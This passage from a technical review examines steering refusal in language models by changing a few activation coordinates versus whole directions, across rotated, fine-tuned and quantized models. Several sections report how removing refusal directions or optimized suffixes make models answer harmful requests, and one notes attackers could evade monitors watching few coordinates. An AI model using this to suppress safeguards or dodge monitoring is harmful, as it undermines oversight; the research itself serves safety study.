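The missing control is to rotate the activations, the steering direction and the selection procedure together. The symmetry of the residual stream makes this possible without retraining:

model: rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it

direction: recompute the refusal direction from the rotated activations

selection: rank the rotated coordinates by the same rule, with new gradients if the rule uses them

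steering: keep different numbers of coordinates and measure the share of steering retained

comparison: repeat this for many random rotations and see where the native axes fall

Steering with all coordinates should have the same effect in every rotated copy, apart from rounding error. Testing this checks the implementation. It also confirms that the direction still works, which Siu and colleagues' control did not do. Repeating the coordinate selection in each copy treats every set of axes equally, as in de Varda and colleagues' comparison. The search for important blocks, which took Siu and colleagues 354 to 446 evaluations per model, would not need repeating because rotation does not move the blocks.

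A useful comparison of the axes would count the coordinates needed to keep a fixed share of the steering effect, say 90 percent. Comparing them only with half of the coordinates would reveal little, because nearly every direction keeps most of its effect with that many. Differences should be clearer with 1 percent of the coordinates or fewer. Researchers should also measure how well each subset induces refusal, since Llama's nine coordinates passed only the test of undoing it.

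When coordinates are selected by size, rotated copies will predictably need about 55 percent of them to hold 95 percent of the squared length, compared with 51 to 54 percent on the native axes. Gradient-based selection is harder to predict. If rotated copies of Llama also needed only about nine coordinates, the search would explain why so few are enough, but if they needed several hundred, the native axes would be special for steering in that model.

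A second rotation, which leaves the few outlier dimensions in place and rotates only the other coordinates among themselves, could then show whether the outliers cause the native axes' advantage. If the advantage disappeared only under the full rotation, it would come from the outliers. If it also disappeared under the partial rotation, ordinary coordinates would have a special role in steering refusal too, but there is currently no direct evidence that they do.

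## Whether few-coordinate interventions survive changes of model, prompt and basis

A list of coordinates that steers refusal in one model may stop working when something changes. Someone who wants to reuse it may face new prompts, a model trained from another random seed, a fine-tuned model, or a copy whose axes a compression tool has rotated. Even where steering still works, it may damage other abilities. Researchers have tested some of these changes and not others:

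| Change | Steering with few coordinates | Steering with a whole direction |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests | Works on similar requests | Works on similar requests |
| New training seed | Apparently untested | Transfers between two sizes of Gemma 2 |
| Further fine-tuning | Apparently untested | Works in one medical model |
| Rotated copy | Apparently untested, but the old list should fail | Works if the vector is rotated too |
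| Quantized copy with the same axes | Apparently untested | Little evidence |
| Side effects | Tested, but not at equal strength | Tested |

A list of coordinates found in one model may fail in another, even if the method for finding them still works there. Siu and colleagues' method gave a similar result in four models, but it would select about as many coordinates from a random direction.

### New prompts

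Siu and colleagues computed their refusal directions from 256 harmful requests and tested steering on 512 others from the same six benchmarks. They chose the steering layer using the test requests, but this choice probably helped full and sparse steering about equally.

Cheng and colleagues ran a stricter test. They built their vectors from four benchmarks of harmful requests, selected coordinates using gradients from a fifth, and steered on a sixth, StrongREJECT. Most of the effect remained, so the selected coordinates are not specific to the requests used to find them. But these benchmarks consist mainly of direct requests in English, and neither group tested few-coordinate steering in other languages or in long conversations.

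Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* compares ordinary safety refusals with refusals that occur because an instruction tells the model to refuse everything, even a harmless question about nuclear fusion. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one direction was enough to induce and suppress safety refusals, and adding more directions helped little. Removing that direction had little effect on refusals caused by the general instruction. Removing only some of the direction's coordinates should have the same limitation.

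The researchers also looked for directions behind general refusal, using pairs of refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Even five directions did not control it, since removing them barely reduced refusals in Llama and made many of Qwen's answers incoherent. However, the researchers measured these directions at the end of an answer, and the safety directions at the end of a request. A vector that marks a completed refusal may differ from one that helps cause it, so this result does not prove that general refusal needs more than five dimensions.

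Steering whole directions is unreliable for many other behaviours. Joschka Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that steering vectors often moved individual answers the wrong way, even when the average effect was right. *Genesis Steering* (2026) summarizes their two predictors of success as good separation between positive and negative examples and consistent differences between the paired activations. Both can be computed from distances and angles, which do not depend on the choice of axes. Also in 2025, Patrick Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of the models. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that activation steering can match prompting for broad traits but does worse when the requested behaviour is more specific. Refusal is therefore an unusually favourable case, and success in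 steering it with a few coordinates may not extend to other safety behaviours.

### New seeds, other models and fine-tuning

A model trained from a new seed need not use the same coordinate numbers, as the outlier dimensions showed. Siu and colleagues varied random seeds only to break ties in their search for important blocks. Between 8 and 12 blocks appeared in every run for a given model, so the search is fairly stable, but this doesn't show whether the same blocks would matter if the model were trained again.

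To test a coordinate list on a model trained from another seed, researchers would first need to match the two models' coordinates using ordinary text. They could then steer the second model with the matched list and with random lists of the same length. If the matched list worked better, its coordinates would have a function that recurs across training runs. Finding a new list of similar length in the second model would be much weaker evidence, because even a random direction has some entries larger than the rest.

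Some evidence suggests that whole directions transfer between models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a matrix and a constant to map activations between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. A refusal vector mapped from either model to the other worked about as well as the receiving model's own vector, though the test averaged only 15 samples at each steering strength and could have missed modest differences. The two models have different numbers of coordinates, and the map can mix all of them, so a vector with nine nonzero entries in one model will usually have thousands of nonzero entries in the other.

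Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so a coordinate is more likely to keep its role in a fine-tuned model than in one trained from scratch. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) studies a version of Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned on medical data. The researchers took a refusal direction from the original model and built it into the attention and feed-forward weights of one layer of the medical model. Attacks with automatically optimized suffixes then succeeded 4 percent of the time instead of 31 percent. On two other attack measures, one rate fell from 18.4 to 10.8 percent and the other rose from 1.4 to 2.8 percent.

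The best layer and token position for extracting the direction can shift during fine-tuning, so the researchers used the original model's direction at the layer they had identified in the medical model. A coordinate list would need the same adjustment. It is an open question whether its largest entries would stay on the same coordinates, but this would be easy to test because the original and fine-tuned models share their axes.

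### Rotated and quantized copies

If a compression tool such as QuaRot or SpinQuant replaces each stream vector x with xQ, one can replace a steering vector s with sQ, and

xQ + sQ = (x + s)Q

The steered vector is then the same point described in new axes, so the model behaves as before, apart from rounding error. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows this for any invertible change of axes between two layers, if the next layer's weights undo it.

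A list of coordinate numbers does not transfer in this way. In the earlier two-coordinate model, we measured the full component of (4, 7) along the refusal direction but corrected only the second coordinate, which gave (4, 0.6).

In the turned axes, the same vector is (8, 1) and the refusal direction is (1, 0). The refusal direction has no weight on the new second coordinate, so correcting only that coordinate leaves (8, 1) unchanged. The correct result is (2.88, −2.84), which is the point (4, 0.6) written in the turned axes.

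To get this answer, one has to rotate the selection as well. Write the selection as a matrix M, called a mask, with a 1 on the diagonal for each selected coordinate and 0 everywhere else. In the turned axes it becomes QᵀMQ:

| | Native axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0, 0 | 0.64, 0.48 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | 0.48, 0.36 |

The full correction in the turned axes is (−8, 0). Multiplying it by the rotated mask gives (−5.12, −3.84), and adding this to (8, 1) gives the required (2.88, −2.84). The rotated mask still projects vectors onto the same line, but none of its entries is zero. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a rotated mask would have nearly 17 million entries. Only rotations that reorder coordinates or flip their signs turn every coordinate list into another coordinate list.

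If the refusal direction r is fixed, we can carry over two vectors instead of storing this matrix. We use r to measure the component to remove, and rM, which contains only the selected entries of r, to determine the correction. In the turned axes, these vectors are (1, 0) and (0.64, 0.48). The intervention works as before, but it changes nearly every coordinate of the rotated copy.

Suppose someone instead recomputes the refusal direction in a randomly rotated copy of the model but keeps the old list of coordinates. On average, the list's share of the direction's squared length will equal its share of the coordinates. Siu and colleagues' list for Gemma 2 2B would fall from 95 to about 51 percent, and Cheng and colleagues' nine coordinates for Llama 3.2 3B would hold only 0.3 percent. The Gemma list might still steer the copy somewhat, because any half of the coordinates would hold about half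 of the squared length on average. Researchers who test such a list should therefore compare it with random lists of the same length.

A simple way to avoid the problem is to make the change before rotating the model. For their capability tests, Siu and colleagues built their masked correction into the matrices that write to the residual stream, so any tool that rotates the resulting model also rotates the correction.

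Quantization without rotation does not change the axes, so a list of coordinates still refers to the same ones. But rounding could change how later layers respond to them, especially where a few large values determine the size of the rounding steps. Researchers could test this by intervening on the same coordinates in full-precision and four-bit copies of one model.

### More than one refusal direction

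A coordinate list also depends on which refusal direction the researcher started from. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to search for refusal directions. Adding such a direction should make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

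Researchers found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Mixtures of these directions with non-negative weights also control it, so the directions form a cone. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as it gained dimensions, and this decline was steeper in small models than in large ones.

Perpendicular directions can have their largest entries on entirely different coordinates. For example, (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0.7, −0.7) are perpendicular and both have length 1. Coordinates 1 and 2 hold 98 percent of the squared length of the first vector and 2 percent of the second. If both directions control refusal, a list containing coordinates 1 and 2 describes one way to control it but doesn't show where the model stores it.

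Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers can mix their effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one refusal direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions whose strength stayed nearly the same at every layer when they removed the others. They found several, although each new one tended to be less effective. Removing four or more of them together suppressed refusal better than removing the standard averaged direction.

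This is good evidence that several directions can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses them all, because the researchers trained every direction towards the same answers, which they had generated with the standard refusal direction. They did show that prompts can affect one of the independent directions. Suffixes optimized partly to suppress it made the model answer 36 percent of harmful requests.

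*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* also reports that different directions, extracted with three methods, work about equally well. Two of these methods probably give nearly the same direction. One averages the differences between harmful and harmless activations, and the other finds the direction that best fits those differences without subtracting their average. If the average is large, both directions will point along it. The third method, principal component analysis, subtracts the average first, so it can give a very different direction. That direction worked in Qwen but not in Llama, so only the Qwen result is much evidence that distinct directions work.

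Venkatesh and Kurapath make the stronger claim that the effects of steering can never identify a unique vector. To a first approximation, adding a vector v changes the model's output by Jv, where J is the matrix of output gradients. If another vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, suppose the output depends on the sum of the first two coordinates and ignores the third. Then (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 10) have the same effect, even though the third coordinate has the largest entry in the second vector. Ranking coordinates by gradient, as Cheng and colleagues did, would avoid mistaking the third coordinate for the most important one.

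The algebra is sound, but the experiments do not show that most directions have no effect. The researchers steered two models towards traits such as formality and politeness, then added random perpendicular vectors, which changed the measured traits little. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted the next-token scores 54 to 105 percent as much as steering did. Random additions evidently change the output a great deal, in ways that a politeness classifier does not measure.

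Venkatesh and Kurapath also report that adding a perpendicular vector changed the output less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second. If the output were equally sensitive in all directions, this ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, because adding a vector moves the internal state by one vector length, while replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves it by √2 lengths.

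Several vectors can have similar effects on one behaviour but differ in their largest entries and side effects. Finding one vector that steers refusal therefore does not identify a unique set of refusal coordinates.

A single direction can have thousands of nonzero entries, so a vector spread over many coordinates does not prove that refusal involves more than one direction. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a vector for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model whose entries, sorted by size, decrease gradually, and interprets this as evidence that refusal is distributed over many dimensions rather than concentrated in a single direction. But the sorted entries of a random direction also decrease gradually.

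### Sparse and dense steering at equal strength

Sparse steering can look more precise than dense steering (steering along a whole direction) just because the comparison is unequal. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show this in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, using features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates an internal vector by combining learned directions, called features, and a researcher suppresses a feature by subtracting its contribution.

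These interventions change a few learned features rather than a few native coordinates. Rotating the model's basis rotates each feature's direction with it, so these interventions cannot be used to test whether native coordinates are special. Comparing them with dense steering still raises the same difficulties as it does for interventions on coordinates.

Luo and colleagues suppressed the 400 to 1,600 features closest to the refusal direction in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They compared each intervention with dense steering that changed the residual stream by the same relative amount. Suppressing features produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful answers than dense steering spread over all layers, but fewer than dense steering applied only in the same layer. In another version, they restricted the dense direction to the space spanned by the selected features. The table gives the share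 of harmful requests that received a coherent, harmful answer.

| Relative change to the stream | Sparse features | Dense, same layer | Dense, restricted to the features' space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 31% | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

Features had a much larger advantage in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but in those models Luo and colleagues compared them only with dense steering across all layers, so those results could reverse too.

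Dense steering induced refusal with less damage to other abilities than amplifying features did. Luo and colleagues raised refusal in Gemma 2 9B until the model complied with no more than 30 percent of the harmful requests in their test. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 3 percentage points with dense steering and by 19 with amplified features.

Sparse interventions can also damage abilities they aren't meant to change. Suppressing 1,600 random features hardly affected refusal but reduced accuracy on the mathematics test from about 70 to 38 percent. Intervening on Llama's nine coordinates may cause similar damage.

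The choice of classifier also affected the results. In Gemma 2 2B, one safety classifier labelled 47.7 percent of answers harmful after feature suppression, while another, which checks whether an answer carries out the request, labelled 0.8 percent harmful. For dense steering, the two gave 42.3 and 36.3 percent. Siu and colleagues used only one classifier, from the same family as the one that gave 47.7 percent. Their method is closer to dense steering, where the two classifiers gave mostly similar results, but a second classifier would still be a useful check.

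### Equal strength for coordinates

There appears to be no similar comparison for native coordinates. Feng and colleagues report better results while changing far fewer activations, but the number of activations changed does not measure how far the vector moves.

If a set of coordinates holds a share f of the squared length of a unit-length refusal direction, steering with only those coordinates adds a vector of length √f but moves the activation a distance f along the refusal direction. The full direction, scaled down to the same length √f, moves it √f. For example, the largest 10 percent of a random direction's coordinates hold about 44 percent of its squared length. Steering with those coordinates moves the activation 0.44 along the refusal direction, while the scaled-down full direction moves it 0.66.

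Selecting coordinates can still help if the original steering vector is poorly aligned with what affects the output. Suppose the steering vector is (3, 4) and the output depends only on the first coordinate. The full vector has length 5 and changes the output by 3. Keeping only the first coordinate gives (3, 0), which has the same effect with length 3. Selection helps here because it turns the vector towards the output's gradient. A researcher could get the same improvement in any basis by training a better dense vector, so greater efficiency would not show that the coordinates are meaningful.

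### The case for short lists

The best argument for changing few coordinates is that it might spare the model's other abilities. In Phi-4-mini, Siu and colleagues' restricted intervention did far less damage than the full one, but probably because it changed fewer blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, it lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.0 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points lost with the full version.

A dense direction can also be trained to cause less damage. Wollschläger and colleagues did this by penalizing changes to harmless answers during training. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, removing the standard direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the trained directions reduced this kind of loss by about 40 percent on average.

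Short lists could also make a model easier to inspect, because a person can examine nine coordinates across many prompts, which is impractical for 3,072. This would help most if the coordinates had recognisable functions, but Cheng and colleagues do not identify what the nine coordinates in Llama represent. A short list saves almost no computation, because measuring a full direction in that model takes only 3,072 multiplications per token, compared with billions for running the model.

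Monitoring only a few coordinates may also miss some attacks. If several directions control refusal, an attacker may be able to suppress one that has little weight on the monitored coordinates. Measuring several full directions would cover more possibilities with little extra computation.

For now, dense directions are the safer choice for tools that must work on more than one copy of a model. Researchers who publish a coordinate list should also publish the full steering vector and identify the exact weights they used. Others can then rotate the vector or map it to another model, which they cannot do with the coordinate list alone.
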